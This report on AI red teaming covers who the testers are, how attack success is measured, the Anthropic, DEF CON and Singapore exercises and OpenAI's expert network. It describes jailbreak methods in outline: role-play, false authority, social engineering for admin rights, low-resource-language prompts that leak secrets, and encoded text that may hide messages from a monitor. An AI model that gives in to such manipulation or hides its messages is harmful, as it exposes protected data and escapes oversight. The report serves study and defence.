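# The people who red-team AI systems: their work, their skills and the tools that support them

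## What red teaming work consists of and who does it

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it behave in harmful, insecure or otherwise unwanted ways. The people who do this, called red teamers, may work full-time, do piecework on an online platform or take part unpaid in a weekend event. The system they test is called the target model, and an input written to provoke a failure in it is called an adversarial prompt. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues wrote in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that almost every company working on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) has a red team workforce of some kind. They added that the public knows very little about who does the work or how, and that most of what it does know comes from the companies' promotional material.

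### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from the United States military, which during the Cold War assigned some of its own people to play the enemy in exercises. The presumed enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Gillespie and colleagues cite Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams and traces the practice back to the Devil's Advocate, an office the Catholic Church created in the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. People in computer security later borrowed the term for specialists who break into an organisation's systems with its permission, so that it can fix the weaknesses before a real intruder finds them. These teams have a definite target, and it is usually clear whether they got in.

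Red teaming changes when the target is a model that answers in ordinary language. Anyone who can write a message can attack it. The failure may be a sentence, such as an insult or false medical advice, and people may disagree about whether it counts as a failure. The same prompt can also produce a different answer the next time. Users can draw out a hateful or biased reply by accident, so testers have to play ordinary customers as well as attackers.

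People disagree about how much of the older craft carries over to AI. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, treat AI red teaming as a specialised branch of computer-security red teaming. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, takes nearly the opposite view, that once prompts become the main means of attack, the term loses part of its security meaning and the work looks more like stress testing of software. The answer affects whom an organisation should hire. Zenko has a different worry. Red teams exist to find faults so that someone can fix them, but he told IEEE Spectrum that "we're just chasing the past" if the system keeps changing during the test.

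### One test from start to finish

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service chatbot that is allowed to explain the returns policy but not to promise refunds, which only staff can do. Companies have reason to care about such limits, because in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for an incorrect claim by its support chatbot.

The work starts with choosing a risk. Somebody has to decide whether an unauthorised refund promise matters more than, say, a wrong delivery date, and how often the shop could tolerate one. This takes judgement about priorities and knowledge of the subject, here consumer law and the shop's own rules. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for red teams to consider before testing begins, including why they chose this vulnerability over another and what level of risk is acceptable.

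Planning the approach takes the most imagination. Gillespie and colleagues describe testers who adopt the persona of a possible adversary, invent a plan that person might follow and then evaluate the results. For the kettle shop, one persona might be a customer who wants a refund without returning the kettle. Another might be an honest customer who has muddled the dates, since a promise to that person costs the shop just as much. In real assignments the persona may be a harasser or a sex trafficker, and playing it can harm the tester psychologically.

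Then the tester writes the target model a message, reads the reply, and changes the wording or the story in response. Much of this takes ordinary skill with language and people. Technical skill matters when the chatbot has access to an order database, or when the tester wants a script to send the same message two hundred times. Many tests use only single messages. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Of these, 19 worked only with single messages, though the interviewees stressed that effective red teaming should include longer exchanges.

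Deciding whether an attack has succeeded is almost entirely a matter of judgement, and that judgement relies on subject knowledge. If the chatbot replies that the customer "should see the money soon", a lawyer and a shop manager might disagree about whether it has promised a refund. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran into this problem while labelling model replies. An annotator who programs can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented fact about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible.

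Documentation takes care and some technical skill. The tester records the exact wording on both sides, the chatbot's version and settings, and the number of failed attempts. Without these details nobody can repeat the test, and because a chatbot's answers can vary, the fault may not appear when the developers check. The report then goes to someone who can change the system. The tester must judge how serious the fault is and who else should see the report, since publishing the method would also help the dishonest customer. Fixing the fault is a separate job that other people often do.

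CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* (2025), based on a December 2024 workshop, points out that red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but cannot guarantee that it has none, even when testers find nothing.

### Who the testers are

A salaried security engineer, a lawyer on a short contract, a stranger on a gig-work site or a curious member of the public could run the kettle test. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues for automation that builds up testers' skills instead of replacing them. It also sorts testers into four groups by how the organiser pays them, what expertise the work requires and how they relate to the organiser.

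| Group | Payment | Expertise | Relation to the organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired experts, such as security analysts or medical professionals | Salary or contract | Specialised knowledge, which is the reason for hiring them | Formal employment or contract |
| Outsourced contractors | By the hour or task | Varies; they typically follow structured guidelines | Through an outside firm that supplies business services |
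| Paid crowdworkers | By the task | Often low at the start, though it can grow with practice | Through a platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or Prolific |
| Volunteers, including users and affected communities | None | Anything from none to a great deal | Informal |

These categories overlap. Gillespie and colleagues note that some outside experts receive prestige, job opportunities or free use of a model instead of money, which puts them in the first row by expertise but near the last by pay. Open calls also attract more than beginners. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 exercise, open to all US residents, whose organisers specifically invited cybersecurity professionals and lawyers, among others. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies exercises by the testers' expertise and number rather than by pay.

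Contest entrants have no row of their own. Zhang and colleagues cite the public challenge at the DEF CON security conference as an example of open participation, which would make its entrants volunteers. That label fits most contests fairly well, because entrants sign up by choice and have no obligation to the organiser beyond following the rules. It fits less well when there is prize money, since none of the four rows covers people who are paid only for results and mostly receive nothing. Contests can also lead to other work. One of the people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed first took part in a 2024 red teaming competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and went on to larger research projects. The scheme also has no row for academic researchers who, like this interviewee, attack models as part of their own studies. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral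 students, and all had a background in computer science.

### Attack success rate

Organisers and researchers often summarise the results of this work in one figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. If the kettle tester sends ten customer stories once each and gets two refund promises, the rate is 20%.

The tester could instead send each story ten times and count it as a success if any reply contains a promise. If every story has the same one-in-five chance on each independent try, the chance that all ten tries fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The expected success rate therefore rises to about 89%, even though the chatbot is the same.

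Some published research compares attacks that were given different numbers of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a comparison in which a new attack scored 89% against a model and an established attack scored 31%. For each harmful request, the new attack could pick the most promising of 392 replies, while the established one was scored on a single reply. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent one model a set of undisguised requests 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is small enough to raise the question of how much the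 attacks' ingenuity contributed.

The judge matters just as much. It may be a person, a program that looks for phrases of refusal, or a judge model, meaning an AI model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. All of them make mistakes, and the mistakes need not fall evenly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures the judge wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

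In their worked example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. A reader who saw only the measured rates would conclude that the first system was safer.

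Wan and colleagues tested real judges in this way. They gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 replies, half from Meta's Llama 2 model and half from Llama 3, and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated Llama 2 more vulnerable, though that gap could be chance, and another rated Llama 3 more vulnerable. By the human labels, the two models differed little, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The evaluator that rated Llama 3 more vulnerable did so partly because it flagged 34 of that model's replies that the human labels did not count. Of those, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests for help with bombs or other weapons. The evaluator scored each reply without regard to the request, so a refusal could be flagged for mentioning a bomb. The human labels came from one annotator, so they are only a reference point.

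### A practice without agreed definitions

Feffer and colleagues had already found the practice as a whole similarly loose, with no consensus on what red teaming covers, who should do it or how to tell whether it has worked. They examined six documented exercises, five by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and the sixth at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. Some organisations ran a single round, while others returned repeatedly to the areas that looked worst. Some looked for one specific danger, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm.

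Reporting also varied. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Public descriptions of the fixes were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether the fixes had worked. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater". They acknowledge that they could see only what companies chose to disclose, so actual practice may have been more orderly than the public record suggests.

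People disagree about what red teaming is partly because they come to it from different fields. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 described it as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, with the aim of covering as much of that space as possible. The other two, trained in language processing, saw it as detecting bad content against labels fixed in advance. These are different jobs with different measures of success. Participants in CSET's workshop at the end of 2024 acknowledged that there were still no best practices. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red teaming papers and found that five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

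The lack of standards causes harm when a company or regulator treats a red-teaming exercise as a score or as proof of safety. A tester who wants to show that the kettle chatbot can promise a refund needs only one good example, not a theory of measurement, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism.

### Research on the testers themselves

For some time, researchers studied the attacks far more than the people making them. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) proposed a workshop for that November's CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. They wrote that "few, if any" scholars in their field had investigated red teaming itself, though an interview study of people who attack language models had appeared in 2023. The organisers, who included OpenAI and Microsoft staff and sociologists of labour, invited 20 to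 30 participants to discuss the concept of red teaming, the labour behind it and the well-being of those who do it. They also wanted to start a lasting research network.

Studies of the workforce followed, including *Organization Matters* (2025), which draws on interviews with practitioners about red teaming inside organisations. By 2026 the question had shifted from whether anyone was studying the testers to how testing could scale while protecting their expertise and well-being. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on this problem, held on 14 April 2026 in Barcelona at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. One part covered principles for humane and effective red teaming, and the other covered practical aids such as scenario libraries and ways to check automated scoring against expert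 judgement. The workshop, called HEARTS (2026), also let people apply by answering a few short questions, an option meant for practitioners, including red teamers, who had never written a research paper.

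## Testers without specialist training: Anthropic's crowdworkers and the DEF CON public exercise

Two early red-teaming exercises required no training in security or machine learning. From November 2021 to June 2022, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to try to provoke bad responses from its experimental models. In August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas took turns testing eight models from different developers. Models have changed so much that the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the records of who took part, how much they did and what they overlooked are still useful to anyone planning such an exercise.

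### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a workforce of 324 people in the United States. Anthropic recruited 307 of them through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, which brought their pay to at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. The Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on these workers, and engineering and computing costs raised the total at least tenfold.

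Only 115 of the 324 crowdworkers filled in a demographic survey. Sixty were women, 54 were men and one was non-binary. Ninety-four described themselves as white and one as Hispanic, and nobody was under 25. Seventy-four had at least a college degree, about twice the national share. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether people of different backgrounds attacked the models differently.

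The instructions asked workers to hold an open-ended conversation and "make the AI behave badly". Researchers still reuse this text, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* used it as one of five templates for simulated tests. Before starting, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. Anthropic suggested some topics and asked for one topic per conversation and no obvious profanity, but it let the worker decide what counted as "harmful". Most conversations had four exchanges or fewer. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful), without knowing which of twelve models they had talked to.

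After every message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Seeing two replies gave the worker two chances to catch a failure each time, which raises the success rates. Anthropic also used the choices to train a preference model, which predicts which of two replies a worker would find less harmful and can therefore score any reply. Anthropic then applied the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chatbot drafts 16 replies and shows only the two with the best scores. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the chatbot so that it writes replies that score well. The workers attacked models of both kinds in three sizes, along with two simpler versions that had no such training and only sample dialogues to imitate.

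### Uneven output and disputed successes

The 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts, but about 50 people made roughly 80% of them. This group averaged some 620 conversations each and everyone else fewer than 30, so the collection mostly reflects the habits of a few dozen people.

One of those poor habits was to reuse a sentence that asked for an insulting term for some group, beginning with some letter, and change only the group and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk encourages this because workers who finish more tasks in an hour earn more. A statistical estimate of each worker's ability to draw out harmful replies also showed that some were much more effective than others. The comparisons between models held up when Ganguli and colleagues allowed for these differences, so the uneven workforce probably reduced the variety of the attacks more than it distorted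 the ranking of the models.

The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. To see whether others agreed, Anthropic had Upwork freelancers review 1,000 of the conversations, with three reviewers for each. It measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

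A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If chance would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree on about three conversations in four. Many of the recorded successes were therefore open to dispute.

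The findings about the models also depended on the measure used. According to the preference model's scores, models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, but size made no clear difference in the workers' own ratings. The scores are the less independent measure, because those models had been trained to score well. Rejection sampling was among the strongest defences on both measures, though Ganguli and colleagues thought it worked largely by making the chatbot evasive. Earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that showing a model 14 examples of good behaviour made it safer, but against live attackers these models did no better than models shown a single example.

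The reviewers most often labelled the attacks as discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, or bullying. Of these, the attacks involving non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler.

The crowdworkers' attacks had gaps that more attempts of the same kind might not have filled. The models had learned from computer code, yet no worker asked for a malicious program. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, got harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the crowd's data contained no attacks of this type. Some workers did ask for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, but Anthropic did not know whether they knew enough chemistry to judge the answers.

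### The well-being survey

Before the work began, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had managed the safety of content moderators at large technology companies. The interviewees advised giving workers clear warnings, freedom to avoid upsetting topics, regular breaks, contact with other workers, and pay for their time instead of quotas. Only the reviewers received all of this. They were paid hourly, shared a chat channel with the research staff, and could preview a conversation and skip it. The Mechanical Turk attackers were warned, could choose their topics and were encouraged to rest, but they were still paid per set and had no shared chat channel.

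The survey, too, went only to the reviewers. It asked how strongly the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Anthropic received 49 responses from 15 people. Average ratings for the five negative emotions ranged from 0.16 (hostile) to 0.31 (upset). The other five averaged higher, from 0.92 (inspired) to 1.73 (attentive), all still below the midpoint of the scale. The written comments were more positive, and one reviewer called the tasks "so fun".

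Ganguli and colleagues concluded that red team members enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. This is plausible for the reviewers, but the evidence for the attackers, who did most of the inventing, is informal feedback. The survey was also optional and staff sent it by hand through the chat channel, so a reviewer who had left because the material was distressing would have been unlikely to answer it.

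### The DEF CON exercise of August 2023

The conference's AI Village ran the 2023 exercise with two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, and had support from the White House. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, describes it as the first public event of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, participants used a platform built by Scale AI to access models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

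About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened on the first day, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. Over two and a half days, 2,244 got a turn. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that participants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks and that the prizes were graphics cards. Anyone who tried every task would have had less than two and a half minutes for each, on average.

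The organisers tied the tasks to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of White House principles. In one task, the model played a company's systems administrator, and the participant, playing an ordinary employee, had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. In another, the participant had to get the model to claim a qualification it could not have, such as a therapist's licence. In their analysis, the organisers grouped the tasks into four categories: factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity.

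The participants produced more than 17,000 conversations, or seven to eight each. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' main conclusions. The methods that worked best were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Participants asked for a story or a role-play, or spoke with authority about a subject until the model agreed with something false. The organisers reasonably inferred that honest users could cause the same failures by accident, since people normally tell chatbots their opinions and circumstances. They also looked for signs that models pushed users towards more extreme views. Models usually answered aggressive messages in kind, which could reinforce the user's existing beliefs, but in a few cases they calmed the exchange.

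The data were less suited to comparing models, partly because the conversations were not labeled by developer. Some developers had also entered research models with little safety training, while others had entered complete services with extra layers of protection. A participant's success might therefore have depended mostly on which system they were given.

### What the two crowds could and could not find

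The two collections overlap surprisingly little. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each by topic, along with failures that ordinary users of a commercial chatbot had flagged in 2023. The shares below are calculated from the study's counts for six of the 20 topics.

| Topic | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON participants | Ordinary users' flagged failures |
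|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Fiction and sexually explicit writing | 16% | 2% | 5% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | 12% | 3% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | under 1% |
| Mathematics | under 1% | 9% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | under 1% | under 1% | 30% |

These differences can't be attributed to the testers alone, because the tasks, the models and the year also differed. Testers given cybersecurity and factual tasks will naturally talk about passwords and facts. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not make testers cover more subjects, because testers drift towards a few of them. This conclusion fits Anthropic's exercise better than DEF CON's, which set 21 specific tasks.

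The last row of the table is more troubling for both crowds. Almost a third of the failures that ordinary users flagged concerned advice and recommendations, but less than 1% of either crowd's conversations did. People told to break a chatbot apparently behave quite differently from its ordinary users. Part of the gap may exist because the commercial product had features that the test models lacked.

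Anthropic assigned workers to models at random, which allowed fair comparisons between models, and its long records for individual workers made it possible to estimate their skill. At DEF CON, time limits prevented a small group from dominating the data as 50 workers had dominated Anthropic's. The DEF CON results could show that many different people could produce a failure with little time to prepare, but not how often the public would encounter it, since participants had chosen to attend a hacker conference and, in many cases, to stand in a long queue.

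Fifty minutes is also short for learning a new skill. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, gave 20 people in South Korea a 20-minute introduction and then 45 minutes to attack a chatbot. Most got stuck at first and improved markedly after their first success. Fourteen of the 20 said the time was too short. If DEF CON's participants learned at a similar pace, many would have had to give up their seats just as they were improving, and with two hours each they might have found failures that nobody found in 50 minutes.

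### Whether a tester's background changes the findings

Advocates of public exercises often argue that a varied crowd will find harms that a company's own staff miss. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* makes this case, arguing in part that in-house teams are not diverse enough and favour the developer's own categories of harm. This could be true because people from a group know better how to provoke prejudice against it, or because they recognise prejudice in a reply that others would accept.

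Weidinger and colleagues tested both possibilities in January 2024 with 225 red teamers living in the United States, who held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. In some tasks, the red teamers tried to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both. The researchers planned for members of the group to make half of these attacks and outsiders the other half.

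Attackers' success did not clearly depend on whether they belonged to the group they were targeting. They got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts against their own group and 29% of attempts against other groups. The model broke at least one rule, assigned or not, in 41% and 35% of attempts, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Group membership did matter for the people who judged the replies. Members of the targeted group found a violation in 45% of the conversations and outsiders in 39%. (The text of the paper gives 30% for outsiders, which does not match its tables.) The difference came mainly from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be chance. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to object when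 the model let a user's offensive remark go unanswered, and to excuse a reply that came with a disclaimer.

On this evidence, an organiser who can recruit only a few people from an affected group should ask them to judge replies before asking them to write attacks. The study does not settle the matter, because two groups of attackers can succeed equally often while finding different problems, and a success rate would not show the difference. The study also recruited too few non-binary people and too few Asian and Hispanic men to meet its targets.

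Kim and colleagues looked more closely at how testers use their own experience in attacks. Their 20 testers were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans look down on as less able. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many based their scenarios on real life. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in certain districts wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, so asked the chatbot to act out a parent's conversation about a tutor. Others used job interviews, family meals and blind dates.

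An outsider might not have thought of the tutor, though they might well have thought of the job interview. But Kim and colleagues had no outsiders attempt the same task, and the testers graded their own work, so the study shows how people use their experience but not that it gets better results. The work also raised the testers' distress, and five of them reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support.

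Language has a clearer effect than identity in the exercises held so far. In November 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought 54 experts from nine Asian countries to test four models for cultural bias. They specialised in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies rather than in attacking software. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) states that they tested in English and then in a regional language, and that 69.4% of the accepted failures came from the regional languages. IMDA acknowledges that part of that gap may reflect how well the testers wrote in each language. Some models also did not officially support every language.

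The experts' main concerns also differed by country. When IMDA asked about them before the testing, experts from India added caste to the list of categories, and those from South Korea added physical appearance. Flattering questions, such as which Korean province has the best-looking people, were especially effective at drawing out stereotypes. Outsiders in the Google study tended not to flag "positive" stereotypes like these, which suggests that a judge from elsewhere might have rejected some of the findings.

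In IMDA's exercise, the experts flagged 2,209 replies and trained annotators accepted 1,335 (60%), which gives an idea of how much review such an exercise needs. About 86% of the accepted failures took only one message. The models' defences were evidently weak, but the organisers had also designed the scoring to encourage single messages, because these are easier to turn into automated tests.

### Public exercises since 2023

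Later organisers addressed some of DEF CON's limits by changing the format. In December 2024 IMDA followed its in-person event with an online one, which 308 people could join at any time over twelve days. They flagged 3,104 replies, and annotators accepted 1,887 of them (61%), almost the same rate as for the 54 experts. But the online testers averaged about six accepted failures each, against about 25 for the experts, who had only half a day. Giving people a longer period to take part from home evidently does not make them spend longer on the task.

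An American exercise dealt with uneven skill by selecting testers from a larger crowd. In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence and the US standards agency NIST enrolled 457 US residents online. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, their three tasks were to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser produce errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an event at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. There, two teams attacked office software from four companies and assessed whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide to testing. Selecting testers this way raises the standard of the attacks, but it also favours the particular skills scored in the first round.

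CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the 2024 DEF CON exercise as "less flashy and more procedural" than the first, with less emphasis on finding a single prompt that worked. Participants submitted reports of flaws, much as security researchers do when they find a bug. *To Err is AI* (2024) puts the turnout at 495 people, who could earn cash bounties for their findings. That was less than a quarter of the 2023 turnout, and writing a report requires much more of a tester than having a conversation does.

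Governments have continued to sponsor such events. The UK's AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan (2025) held a month-long prize contest that drew 1.8 million attempts. In January 2026, IMDA ran a second exercise in Singapore, with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. This time participants attacked simulated applications instead of bare models, trying to extract information the applications were supposed to protect.

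IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports weaker protection outside English. In its most striking example, a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get a secret out of one application in English, but succeeded at once with a simple question in Khmer, the language of Cambodia. One participant's experience with one application cannot establish how large the gap usually is. Luck may also have played a part, because the same prompt sometimes worked and sometimes failed. However, the 2024 results, which came from different tasks, also showed weaker protection outside English.

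### What developers did with the results

Anthropic's exercise has the most direct link between testers and a changed model. The workers' choices trained the preference model, which shaped the later chatbots that crowdworkers then attacked. This was possible because Anthropic both paid the testers and controlled the training. The company also published the conversations for other researchers, while warning that someone could use them to train a harmful model.

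Public exercises have no such built-in route, and their results have mostly gone into policy discussions and data sets. Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers shared the 2023 findings with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. The organisers also released the conversations and suggested that developers could use them to measure refusals or toxic language. But a developer who wanted to fix a particular model would first have had to work out which conversations came from that model.

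Singapore's 2024 exercise led to plans for automated tests of cultural bias, because IMDA found human testing and annotation too expensive to repeat at scale. India's national AI programme was considering a similar exercise in more Indian languages. Both steps could help developers later, but neither fixes any of the four models tested.

The 2026 exercise produced more specific advice. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) lists filters that try to detect a user's intention, separate protections for each language, and repeated tests to catch answers that vary. It also describes a case from a related Singaporean scheme in which companies submit their own products for testing. The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, entered a chatbot meant only to explain staff benefits. When testers asked it in Thai about the stock market, it named particular shares in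 a way that could pass for investment advice. The bank had expected a routine check. Unlike the DEF CON participants, these testers worked on a single identified product whose owner had asked for the results.

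## Outside experts recruited by OpenAI

Anthropic could not be sure that its crowdworkers understood the dangerous answers they asked for. OpenAI has dealt with this problem by recruiting domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a field such as law or biology rather than for their skill in attacking models.

### From single launches to a standing network

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's use of outside testers to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator. The best-known early case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after more than 50 outside experts had tested it. That figure comes from the model's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that the group leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking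 Western countries.

For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the chance that the model might act on its own or seek power. It was more concerned with misinformation and bias in pictures for DALL-E 3, an image generator released later that year. The GPT-4 testers discovered that the model could read and write encodings such as Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. OpenAI then studied whether GPT-4 could disguise a text so that another model could recover it.

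At first OpenAI assembled a new group for each major launch. In 2023 it published an open call, *Red Teaming Network*, for experts to join a standing pool that it could consult at any stage of a model's development. The call listed 26 fields, including child safety, finance and linguistics. OpenAI wanted people with proven expertise and no conflicts of interest, and it favoured a mix of backgrounds and regions, and fluency in more than one language. Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with AI.

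The work was too occasional to provide a living. Members might give as little as five to ten hours a year, and OpenAI chose people separately for each project, so a member might not test a given model. The company promised to pay members for their time on projects but did not state a rate. Members could still publish their own research, but a non-disclosure agreement covered their work for OpenAI, some of which could stay confidential indefinitely.

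### How a campaign works

OpenAI's staff draw up the first list of fields, because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model is supposed to do. They try to state each risk as a question about what could go wrong, who would suffer and who would cause it. The experts then narrow or widen the list. Ahmad and colleagues give sample questions for each field. For the natural sciences, these cover whether the model changes how fast a piece of work can be done, what it costs or how much expertise it takes, and where the model's mistakes could hurt someone who relied on it.

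The company must also decide which version of the model the testers will see.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model with no safety measures | What the underlying model can do | It is harder to use and quite unlike the product |
| Unreleased model with some safety training | How well the model itself refuses | It lacks the product's other defences |
| Unreleased model with its surrounding safeguards | Whether some of those safeguards hold | It may still lack monitoring and action against abusive accounts |
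| Released product | How all the defences work together | The public already has it |

Testing early can reveal a danger while there is still time to change the training, but later changes may make the finding obsolete.

How testers access the model also affects the results. A programming interface allows scripted tests, a chat window is closer to what customers will use, and a specialised screen can display several replies side by side with questions about each. OpenAI also gives testers written instructions that describe the model, its known limits and the most important risks. It keeps these instructions open-ended when it is looking for unfamiliar problems and makes them more specific when it has a particular threat in mind.

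Testers record the conversation, the type of problem and its severity. They may also explain how they rated the severity, which helps staff who don't know the field. OpenAI then compares the findings with its policies. Some replies plainly break a rule, but where no rule applies, the company has to decide whether to write one or change how it wants the model to behave.

During testing, GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the tester's own voice without being asked. A fraudster could use this ability, but it was also a fault in a product that was supposed to speak in preset voices. OpenAI used the preset voices as the standard for safeguards and automated tests that detect when the model departs from them. The testers had a wide range of voices and accents, and their data also helped OpenAI check how well the model performed, and when it refused, for different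 speakers.

Written prompts are easier to produce in large numbers. Testers of DALL-E 3 found weaknesses involving misleading pictures, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused the forbidden ones or rewrote them sufficiently. A few hours of an expert's time can thus become a test that the company runs on later versions. The larger set is still based on what the testers thought of, and GPT-4 may have missed the same problems when writing the prompts and when grading the results.

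### What a domain expert can judge

A skilled attacker can show that a model will answer a forbidden question, but only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the answer is correct and whether it would give a malicious person anything they could not easily get elsewhere.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which expert review made a danger look less definite than the test score alone suggested. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version of the model that OpenAI had prepared to answer without the usual refusals. In a test about evading biosecurity screening, one answer received full marks on both scoring criteria, which SecureBio had never seen before. Its experts reviewed the answer and doubted that the approach was efficient or reliable, so it remains uncertain whether it would work in practice.

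Experts can also estimate how much a model helps, which an attack success rate does not measure. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red teaming among its biological tests, as well as "uplift trials", which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, reports that at least a dozen experts took part and gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4. They found that it saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights.

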